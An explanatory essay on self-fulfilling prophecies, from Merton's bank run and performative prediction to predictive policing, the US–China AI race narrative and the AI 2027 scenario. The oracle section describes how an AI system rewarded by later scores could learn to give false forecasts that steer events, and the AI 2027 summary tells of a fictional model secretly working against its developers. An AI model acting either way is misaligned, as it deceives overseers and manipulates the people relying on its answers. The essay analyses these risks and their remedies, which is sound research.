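# Self-fulfilling prophecy and stories of AI race and AI doom

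## What is a self-fulfilling prophecy, and how can a forecast cause what it predicts?

A self-fulfilling prophecy is an initially false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). Its opposite is the self-defeating prophecy, which leads people to act in ways that make it false, as when a warning of heavy traffic keeps drivers at home. Social scientists have looked for such effects in bank panics, classrooms, medical treatment and conflicts between states. Since 2020, machine-learning researchers have also had a mathematical theory of forecasts that change what they forecast.

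The idea now comes up often in arguments about AI. Some critics hold that talk of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, helps to start that race. Others suspect that warnings about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human at nearly all such tasks, attract people to building it. A newer worry is that language models, which learn from large amounts of text, may learn misalignment from stories about dangerous AI, meaning that they pursue aims or act in ways their developers did not intend. These claims are hard to prove because a self-fulfilling prophecy looks, afterwards, much like a forecast that would have come true anyway.

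### Merton's bank and four conditions

Merton started from what he called the Thomas theorem, a sentence by the sociologist W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." People act on what they believe about a situation, and their actions have effects whether or not the belief is true.

Merton's example, set in 1932, is an invented bank called the Last National Bank, which is sound. One Wednesday, a rumour that it is insolvent leads factory workers to withdraw their savings. No bank keeps enough cash to repay every depositor at once, so each withdrawal weakens it, and the growing queue persuades more depositors that the rumour is true. By the end of Thursday, the bank is insolvent. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that prompts new behaviour, which then makes the false idea come true. He also noticed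 that such errors last because anyone who spread the rumour can point to the ruined bank as proof.

Merton, who cared more about race than about banks, gave the example of white trade unionists in the United States who kept Black workers out of their unions because, they said, Black workers broke strikes and undercut wages. Because they were shut out of the unions and many jobs, thousands of Black workers took jobs with strikebound employers after the First World War, and the unionists saw this as confirming their opinion. As evidence that the exclusion led to the strikebreaking, Merton noted that Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions later admitted Black members. He also described two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each responds to the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones until their stockpiles make war likely. Critics now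 make a similar argument about AI.

The Thomas theorem alone is too broad to sort such cases, since almost any false belief has some real consequence. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a handbook chapter, narrowed the idea to a sequence that a researcher can check. Someone believes that a thing has a certain property, acts on that belief, and by acting gives the thing the property. Biggs added a counterfactual test: had the person believed something else, the outcome would have been different. He also loosened Merton's demand that the belief be false. When police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it may be meaningless to ask whether the crowd was "really" violent beforehand. It is enough that restraint by the police would have let the crowd go home peacefully. Put together, Merton's definition and Biggs's test come to four conditions:

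1. The belief was false, or the matter was still unsettled, when people came to hold it.
2. Someone acted on the belief.
3. That action produced the outcome.
4. The outcome would not have come about otherwise.

Some of Merton's own examples of self-fulfilling prophecy are open to doubt. He argued that whites gave Black children poor schools because they thought the children less intelligent, and then took the children's results as evidence. Biggs doubted that the belief caused the behaviour. It may have been a rationalisation for hatred and fear, in which case changing the belief alone would not have led to better schools. Merton also used the example of a bank run. Runs certainly forced sound banks to suspend withdrawals, but Biggs found little evidence that they often destroyed those banks. Studies of American banks in the 1930s, including those caught in the Chicago panic of 1932, show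 that the banks that failed were already weaker than the ones that survived, which suggests that many depositors who ran were roughly right about their banks.

Studies in schools show that an expectation can cause what it predicts, but that this does not happen much. In experiments, researchers told teachers that certain pupils, chosen at random, had unusual promise. Under the most favourable conditions, those pupils later scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on IQ tests than the others. But teachers' ordinary expectations mostly match their pupils' earlier results, so there are few false beliefs to come true. The effect also fades over later years.

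The four conditions leave out one of Biggs's criteria, that at least some of the people involved must wrongly think their belief merely reflected the facts. This excludes conventions such as driving on the left, which drivers know they follow only because everyone else does. Such misreading helps explain why a loop persists, but it seems less essential for deciding whether a belief caused an outcome. A politician who provokes a foreign enemy on purpose may understand the causes while the voters do not.

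Merton looked to institutions to stop a self-fulfilling prophecy and had little faith in education. American bank suspensions averaged 2,276 a year in the four years around the crash of 1929, and 28 a year in the twelve years after the federal government introduced deposit insurance and other banking laws. Insured depositors had no reason to rush to withdraw their money, whatever they had heard. Given what later research found about weak banks, insurance against panic probably explains only part of that drop.

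### Prophecies that defeat themselves, and forecasts that survive publication

Merton mentioned the self-defeating prophecy only in a footnote, where he called it the "suicidal prophecy". It is harder to study than the self-fulfilling kind because a warning that people heed can look like a false alarm once the danger has passed, which is known as the preparedness paradox. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for a prediction's influence on the predicted event, whether it helps to cause the event or to prevent it. He named it after the king whose father helped bring a prophecy about by trying to escape it. The investor George Soros later built a view of financial markets on a related idea, reflexivity, in which traders' opinions move prices, prices affect how the companies fare, and the companies' results influence traders' opinions.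 Reflexivity is looser than Merton's concept, since a market can swing for years without making any particular belief true.

People react to forecasts, which makes it unclear whether anyone can publish a correct forecast of human affairs. If the forecaster adjusts for the reaction, people will react to the adjusted forecast too. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, writing the same year about election polls, showed that a published forecast can still be correct. Suppose the forecast and the outcome are both percentages between 0 and 100, and plot the outcome against the forecast. If small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome, the curve has no jumps, so it must somewhere meet the diagonal line where forecast and outcome are equal. A forecast at that point remains correct after everyone has read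 it. In Simon's case, a correct poll exists whether voters flock to the predicted winner or rally to the underdog.

The theorem guarantees little more than that a correct forecast exists. To find it, the forecaster must know how people will react. There may also be several correct forecasts. Merton's bank has at least two, because it would survive if everyone believed it was safe and fail if everyone believed it was finished. Either forecast would be accurate if everyone believed it, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

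### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. Standard theory assumes that a model is trained and used on cases drawn from the same fixed distribution. They let the distribution depend on the model, writing D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when someone uses a model with parameters θ to make decisions. For example, if a lender predicts that a borrower will default and therefore charges a high interest rate, the high rate makes default more likely.

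A model can be best in two senses. It is performatively stable if, on the data it brings about, no other model would have a lower expected loss (the average penalty for error). Retraining a stable model on fresh data therefore returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when each model is judged on the data it would itself bring about. In symbols, the optimal θ minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where ℓ is the loss and Z is drawn from D(θ), so the distribution changes with θ. The stable model, θ_S, minimises the same quantity with the distribution fixed at D(θ_S).

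In practice, people handle shifting data by retraining the model repeatedly. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this settles on a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data distribution moves when the model changes by one unit, β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change, and γ measures how strongly the loss curves upward around its minimum. Roughly, the data must not shift too much in response to the model. Each round of retraining then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. The condition cannot be loosened, because whenever it fails they could construct cases in which retraining never settles.

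A simple bank shows what this means. Left alone, it has a 10% chance of failing. Publishing a forecast frightens depositors and adds half the forecast figure to the risk:

chance of failure = 10% + ½ × forecast

An analyst first publishes a forecast of 10%, which raises the risk to 15%. The analyst corrects the forecast to 15%, the risk rises to 17.5%, and the forecasts keep rising until they settle at 20%. Under squared error γ equals β, so ε must be below 1 for the forecasts to settle. Here ε is ½, so the forecast's distance from 20% halves each time, from ten points to five to two and a half. At 20% the forecast is exactly right, but the risk is double what it would have been if nobody had published anything, and nobody could discover this from a record of forecasts and failures at that level. If each point of forecast instead added a full point of risk, the forecasts would climb by ten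 points a round until failure was certain, as in Merton's Black Wednesday.

A forecast could instead lower the risk by half the forecast figure, perhaps because the owners respond by raising capital. Successive forecasts would then be 10%, 5%, 7.5% and 6.25%, overshooting by less each time and settling near 6.7%. That final forecast is also accurate, but this time publishing it has made the bank safer.

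For some reactions, no single forecast is stable. Suppose the government rescues the bank whenever the forecast is 50% or more, and otherwise the bank fails. Every definite forecast is then wrong, and a retrained model keeps flipping between 0 and 100%. Perdomo and colleagues gave an example with this structure. More recent work avoids the problem by letting the forecaster randomise. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning algorithms, those whose average regret over past choices shrinks to zero, reach stability however the world reacts. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) explains this kind of stability in terms of a mixture of models, from which the forecaster draws one at random before each prediction. In the rescue example, the forecaster would alternate between 50% and just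 below it. The bank would fail about half the time, and no fixed forecast would do better on the resulting record. Stability is therefore fairly easy to achieve, but a stable forecast can still do harm.

### Oracles that gain by steering

The gap between stable and optimal forecasts matters for an AI safety proposal called the oracle, a powerful system that people build only to answer questions. People act on its answers, so an oracle can affect the world even though it cannot act directly, a restriction meant to limit the damage it can do.

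In the example of the bank whose risk rises with the forecast, suppose the developers score an oracle by squared error, the square of the difference between its forecast and what happened (1 for failure, 0 for survival). If it answers 20%, the bank fails one time in five, and the expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If it answers 0%, depositors stay calm, the bank fails one time in ten, and the expected squared error is 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. The false answer scores better than the true one because it makes the outcome easier to predict. Here the depositors benefit. But if the forecast added nine tenths of its value to the risk, instead of half, the best answer would be 100%, because the bank would then fail for certain and the error would be zero.

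Whether a real system would learn to do this depends on its training. A model that engineers refit to past records treats those records as fixed and drifts towards 20%. If developers instead have a system try out answers and reinforce the ones that later score well, training pushes it towards 0%. This can happen even if no one gave the system a goal of managing banks. It would still be misaligned, because its developers wanted a true answer but rewarded something else.

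Stuart Armstrong, with Xavier O'Rorke, proposed a remedy in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). On randomly chosen occasions, a device hides the oracle's answer so that nobody reads it, and the developers score the oracle only on those occasions. An unread answer cannot influence anything, so the oracle cannot raise its score by steering events. In the bank example, the best answer is then 10%, the risk without a forecast. But once somebody reads that answer, the risk is 15%. Armstrong's oracle therefore predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which is useful for some questions and irrelevant to others. The method also needs enough occasions on which people can do without the answer and still find out later what happened.

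### Predictive policing

The most studied real example is predictive policing. The software uses records of past crime to mark where officers should patrol next. Officers then record the crimes they come across, and those records enter the next forecast.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the process with an urn of balls in two colours, one for area A and one for area B. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball decides which area the only officer patrols, and the ball goes back in the urn. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gains another ball of that colour. When the two areas have equal crime, the long-run share of patrols is random and depends on the starting balls, so it doesn't reflect the equal crime rates. With even a slight difference, such as 10% in A and 11% in B, every patrol eventually goes to B.

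The reason is that patrols get counted twice. Suppose B receives 60 of every 100 patrols. Those 60 yield about 6.6 records, while the 40 in A yield 4. B then supplies 62% of the new records although it has 52% of the crime, so its share of patrols grows again.

The correction is to discard records from a place in proportion to how often police go there. After a discovery, someone draws a second ball, and the urn gains the new one only if the two colours differ. In the example, this keeps 40% of B's records and 60% of A's, leaving 2.64 and 2.4, a ratio of exactly 11 to 10. Using Oakland figures, Ensign and colleagues found that the uncorrected urn sent every patrol to the busiest area when the right share was 56.7%, while the corrected urn stayed close to that share. Adding crimes that residents report themselves reduced the error but didn't remove it. The correction relies on the generous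 assumption, which they acknowledged, that police and residents both record crime at its true rate. Where residents of some districts seldom call the police, the forecasts would be skewed even without the patrol feedback loop.

The urn model may not be a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense. Only the crime records change in the model, not crime itself, and Biggs insisted that the world must come to match the belief, not just that someone thinks it does. The prediction fulfils itself as a forecast of where police will record crime, but if it is read as a forecast of where crime happens, it is wrong and nothing is left to correct it.

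Kristian Lum and William Isaac gave the best-known demonstration of feedback in predictive policing in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading vendor of predictive policing software, on Oakland's police records of drug crime and compared the results with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Estimated use was about equal across racial groups, but the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. To test for feedback, they increased the number of crimes observed in each targeted place by 20% and fed the added crimes back into the algorithm. It assigned a steadily higher probability to crime being concentrated in the places it had already targeted.

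The 20% was an assumption. The Markup (2021) noted that the study involved no actual PredPol predictions, and critics objected that the company did not forecast drug crime. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the loop does not depend on the drug-use estimates, because any algorithm that learns from uncorrected records will drift if patrols turn up extra crime. She is right, but her reply does not establish how much extra crime patrols turn up.

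A field trial in Los Angeles seemed to provide evidence against this. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports on the trial, which ran in three police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers were randomly assigned a map of twenty small target boxes drawn by either an algorithm or a human analyst, and they did not know which they had. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes on algorithm days, but there was also roughly twice as much crime there, and arrests per crime were about the same or lower.

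This evidence comes from real patrols, but it addresses a narrower question than Lum and Isaac's. The study compared the software's maps with analysts' maps, which may have had the same bias. The software used burglaries and car thefts, which victims mostly report themselves, so there was little room for double counting. The two kinds of day alternated within the same divisions, so any slow drift in the records would presumably have affected both. Brantingham and Mohler had also helped to found PredPol, though they wrote that pessimism may be warranted if the data shift towards arrests or offences where officers have discretion.

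Later field evidence suggests that whether a crime forecast fulfils or defeats itself depends on the offence. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied a large American jurisdiction that changed the mix of crimes behind its PredPol maps in November 2019. The software kept computing boxes from the old mix but did not send them to officers, so Jabri could compare mapped boxes with similar places that police had not been told to visit. Being on the map cut serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per thousand boxes, or nearly 30%, with no sign that the crime had moved to neighbouring areas, so for these crimes the forecast was self-defeating. Traffic incidents, which mostly come to light because an officer is there, appeared to rise, though the evidence for this is weak. Reports of gunfire, one of the software's inputs, also rose by about half a call per thousand boxes.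 The data therefore contained some self-fulfilling feedback, but the fall in the other inputs was several times larger.

Although crime fell, the racial gap in arrests for serious violence widened in the targeted boxes, because arrests of white people fell while arrests of Black people showed no clear change. Jabri had no direct record of where officers went, and the results come from one jurisdiction over about nine months.

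Policing without the software would probably not have been neutral either. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days in Baltimore under predictive software and under the older practice of sending officers to known hot spots. The older practice also produced feedback and bias. The software was on average fairer and more accurate over the period, but its bias grew faster, and in some runs it sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods.

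## Does talk of an AI race help to cause one?

American politicians and technology executives often describe AI development as a contest with China that one side will win. Critics call this the race narrative, and some think that repeating it could bring the race about. This would resemble Merton's example of two nations that arm themselves because each expects war.

Two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, raised the problem early. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) treated the race narrative as a separate danger from an actual race. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and that the risk of conflict would rise. The distinction makes sense because a legislature that believes it is in a race may drop a safety rule even if it has no rival. They wanted researchers to help find other ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration and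 responsible progress. But they accepted that the talk reflected real changes. Companies were competing for a small pool of researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) have since set out how talk could turn into a race. In their account, officials who believe in a race speed up investment, and the other country takes this as a sign of hostile intent and invests more in turn. The first country's officials then take that as proof that they were right. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* describes the rhetoric and lobbying as creating "a self-fulfilling prophecy of competition". The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge published a collection of essays against the race framing, with contributors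 including the technology policy expert Verity Harding and the historian of war Lawrence Freedman. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that they think the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. So far these are accounts of what could happen.

### What a race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

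A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. Against this, the team runs an extra risk of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway. With n equally placed teams, that costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

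s = μ / (n × e)

with s capped at 1. If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster is therefore 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

The same formula can be used to calculate the effect of a mistaken belief, though Armstrong and colleagues did not use it for this. A team with no rivals has no reason to give up any safety, so it chooses a safety level of 1. If it wrongly believes that it has one rival, it chooses 0.5, and the risk rises from zero to 50%. If its haste then draws in a real rival, 0.5 becomes the equilibrium choice and the original mistake is hard to see. Talk of a race could also raise enmity. With μ still at 1, two teams whose enmity is 0.5 choose complete safety, but if each comes to see the other's victory as a catastrophe, safety falls by half.

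Armstrong and colleagues concluded that accurate information can raise the danger. In the two-team case, the risk of disaster is one half when nobody knows any capabilities. It is two thirds when each team knows only its own capability, and also when both teams know both. In the last case, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, and the average lead is just a third. A true report that a rival is close behind may therefore do as much harm as a false one. But the model assumes the teams already want to win a race, so it can't be used to explain what starts one.

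### The case for racing

American alarm about Chinese AI goes back to 2017, when the State Council in Beijing published a plan for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

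Two documents from 2024 shaped the current AI race. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and argued that the free world's survival depended on reaching superintelligence before China. In November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

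Since then Washington has adopted the language more than the programme. President Trump revoked his predecessor's safety reporting rules in January 2025, and that July the White House published an AI Action Plan called "Winning the Race". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Arbel and Tokson report. Yet several of Trump's advisers rejected the idea that AGI was near. David Sacks, then the White House's AI lead, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, and the administration has let the chipmaker Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy is using federal data and supercomputers to build AI tools for science. His executive order compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project,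 but the mission's stated purpose is faster scientific discovery, not AGI.

The case for racing is stronger than its critics sometimes allow, and it does not depend on China racing now. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls it the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, progress accelerates, so that even a lead of a few months keeps growing. The leading country could develop weapons that no rival can counter, or missile defences good enough to cancel out a nuclear deterrent. Other countries would then have to accept the winner's terms, perhaps permanently, and a government that waited for proof of a rival's intentions might wait too long. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the main critics of the race narrative, has written that a lasting advantage of this kind is plausible.

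Aschenbrenner also argued that a country well ahead could spend part of its lead on making its systems safe, and that once China saw it would lose, the United States could offer it a share of the benefits in return for accepting controls. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) debates whether the race is more dangerous than the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. If the ambiguous period is more dangerous, getting through it quickly might be another advantage of speed.

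If these premises hold, objecting that American racing would provoke China isn't enough. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* identifies a separate claim that racing is America's best option even after rivals react. Someone who accepts that claim can acknowledge the feedback loop and still want to race.

### Why the same premises may count against it

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument the two main premises behind a race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and act to survive. They argue that, on these premises, a race would be self-defeating for three reasons.

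One risk of a race is war. If China's leaders knew that an American project would end their nuclear deterrent, they would have reason to attack it before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. The United States could avoid this if China did not grasp the stakes, but then there would be no rival to race. It could try to hide the project, though the energy use and construction would probably reveal it. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would not have the lead that was supposed to give it time for safety work.

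Another danger is loss of control. A system able to overwhelm the world's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it, and the rapid progress that would give one country a decisive lead would also leave the least time to work out how to control the system. The third danger is that the few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and so could threaten the democracy it was meant to protect.

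From this, Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, not the better-known prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better to race if its rival races, and to hold back if its rival holds back. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

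In a prisoner's dilemma, both countries would race whatever they believed about each other, so talk could not be to blame. A trust dilemma has two stable outcomes, as there were for Merton's bank, and which one occurs depends partly on what the countries believe. On Katzke and Futerman's figures, a state should hold back as long as it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so race talk would have to destroy almost all trust to make racing the better choice. If winning alone were worth 8 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to one in three, and if it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement between racers and critics is therefore about how good it would be to win alone.

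The figure of 2 is an assumption, and part of the reasoning behind it is open to doubt. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing, but they find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless computing, at least until one side's AI is visibly improving itself very quickly. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government would rationally go ahead. If American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not, they will build it if they think the two outcomes equally bad. To avoid this, Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement that each side can check. That may be possible while such a project needs enormous data centres, but Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms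 eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Most of the published evidence suggests that the Chinese government was not racing to AGI when Americans began to say that it was. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. He thinks the actual race is mostly between American companies. Also in 2025, he and the researcher Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and that the country's leaders had not made AGI a national target. They found no sign of major state investment in a Manhattan Project-style effort.

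Chinese planning documents support the same conclusion. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of Chinese AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI, but commits the country only to exploring ways of developing it. The government also has not moved to concentrate computing power in one place, which a serious state project would probably require. Chinese companies have far less money than American ones. Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

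In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear public sign of a Chinese attempt to reach superintelligence first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) had similarly concluded in *Against racing to AGI* that no AGI race was under way, though some people evidently believed one was.

These sources are less independent of one another than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 paper and the research behind the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote *Against racing to AGI*, draw on his work. But the Chinese plans are public, so others can check how these sources interpret them. A secret project would leave less trace in such documents, but it would have to hide the same kinds of power stations and building sites that Katzke and Futerman thought would expose an American one.

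There is evidence on the other side. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues point to a Chinese announcement of one trillion yuan for AI and robotics, and to reports that the Chinese authorities have warned leading AI figures not to travel to the United States. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own systems on Claude's answers. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and thinks that neither is regulated in any meaningful sense. *The Great AI Game*, published by the Austrian institute oiip, calls the contest between the United States and China "genuinely first-past-the-post".

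This evidence shows that Chinese companies are trying hard to catch up and that the state wants a strong AI industry. It is weaker evidence of a national effort to reach AGI first. Part of the dispute is over the word "race", which can mean ordinary rivalry over chips, models and talent, or a contest to reach AGI first, after which the loser can never recover. The ordinary rivalry has plainly been going on for years, and people in American policy debates often cite it as evidence of a race to AGI.

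### Do Chinese decisions respond to American talk?

In the narrower sense of a race between states to reach AGI, it was at best unsettled whether an AI race existed when Americans came to believe in one, which is enough to meet the first condition of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Americans have also acted on the belief. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the analyst Paul Triolo links the sweeping chip export controls of October 2022 to the fear that China might reach AGI first. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its submission on the Action Plan, including when it argued for looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces how the same framing spread through both parties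 in Congress.

Some of this behaviour would have occurred anyway. Companies usually dislike regulation even without a foreign rival, and belief in a race may be an excuse for the policy rather than its cause. Biggs raised the same doubt about racist beliefs and bad schools. The export controls are a better example of the belief causing a policy, because they reduce American chipmakers' sales and so are harder to explain as corporate self-interest.

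Chinese reactions are also easiest to see in the case of the export controls. Phenomenal World (2025) judged that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it, and Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" of American restrictions and Chinese retaliation. Talk in Washington can feed this loop even if nobody in Beijing has read Aschenbrenner, because the talk shapes American policy and China responds to the policy. So far, China's known response has been to seek leverage over the United States and to do more with fewer chips, which makes the technological rivalry more intense but is not yet a state race to AGI.

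China also learns from American successes. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. According to Arbel and Tokson, its existence was enough to show competitors that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Racing ahead may therefore speed up a rival, and this effect does not depend on Americans talking about China.

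There is little direct evidence that American words change Chinese decisions. The best published example is an anecdote. Samm Sacks, an American researcher on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released the Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan, which opens by claiming a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. If that is typical, race talk weakens the people most likely to hold China back. But it is only one remark, and eight months later the five-year plan still used cautious wording on general AI. Rendall and colleagues describe a future danger, that China "may feel compelled" to race if the narrative takes hold.

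The fourth condition, that the outcome would not have come about otherwise, is the hardest to test. China set out to lead in AI before most of the American talk began, and American companies, some of them founded out of fear about AI safety, would compete even without a Chinese threat. If China did start a crash programme for AGI, its leaders might be responding to American rhetoric, or they might simply share Aschenbrenner's beliefs about superintelligence. The programme's timing could help to distinguish these explanations. The critics' case would be stronger if the programme followed an American one and Chinese officials cited that one to defend it, whereas a programme that followed a technical breakthrough would suggest that the race was coming anyway.

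## Do warnings of AI catastrophe hasten it or help to prevent it?

People who warn of an AI catastrophe usually predict that very powerful AI is coming and that it may end in disaster. A warning may draw money and talent into AI and so bring powerful systems sooner. It may at the same time make developers and governments more careful, which could make the prediction of disaster self-defeating.

### AI 2027 and its readers

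The best-known recent warning, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a month-by-month story of how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, might build superintelligence. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project.

In the story, OpenBrain's AI matches the best human programmers by March 2027 and the best AI researchers by August, and becomes superintelligent in December. China steals one of the company's models and stays about two months behind. Researchers then find signs that the newest model is secretly working against them, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to slow down. In the ending the authors thought more likely, the race goes on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other ending, a delay of a few months gives humans just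 enough time to keep control.

*AI 2027* states that its goal is accuracy and that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". In a footnote, its authors also deny hoping to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but they did want to have an effect. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that a concrete scenario feels more pressing to a wide audience than an abstract argument and gives critics something definite to dispute.

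Saffron Huang, who works on the social effects of AI, objected soon after publication that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately is counterproductive. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she argued that a smooth story by authors with strong forecasting records makes the outcome seem inevitable and does not show readers where they could change it. She compared this to venture capital, where hype about a technology attracts the money that makes it succeed. By her account, Kokotajlo replied that the authors did not want a self-fulfilling prophecy and did not expect to have that much influence, though Huang thought he underrated his influence. He also said that policy proposals would come later, and that a broad public conversation was better than lobbying a few powerful people.

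She was probably right about that. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. The AI Futures Project also runs exercises in which people act out the arrival of AGI, and participants have included congressional staffers and researchers from the leading companies. In May 2025, Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for The New York Times in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Later that month, Vice President JD Vance told Douthat that he had read the scenario. Asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

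A single interview doesn't show whether the scenario changed Vance's views, or in which direction. Critics can cite that answer as proof that the scenario led a powerful reader to fear China more than AI, but officials in Washington had seen new technology as a contest with China for years. It was arguably more surprising that Vance did not rule out a pause.

The forecast has moved back and forth. When *AI 2027* was published, its authors' single most likely year for AGI was 2027, though their median estimates were later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the story, a figure the pair later raised to 75%. In November, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help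 from AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the story. Its authors all now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. They put the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

This does not show that the forecast caused its own success. AI companies were already trying to automate their research when the scenario appeared, and it is hard to see how a website could have made their models better at it. The part that readers could most easily bring about is the race between governments. In the story, China's leader nationalises AI research in mid-2026 and begins gathering the best researchers at a single site, but Rendall and colleagues had seen no clear sign of such an effort by October 2026. So far, the scenario has been most accurate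 where it probably had the least influence, as one would expect of an ordinary forecast.

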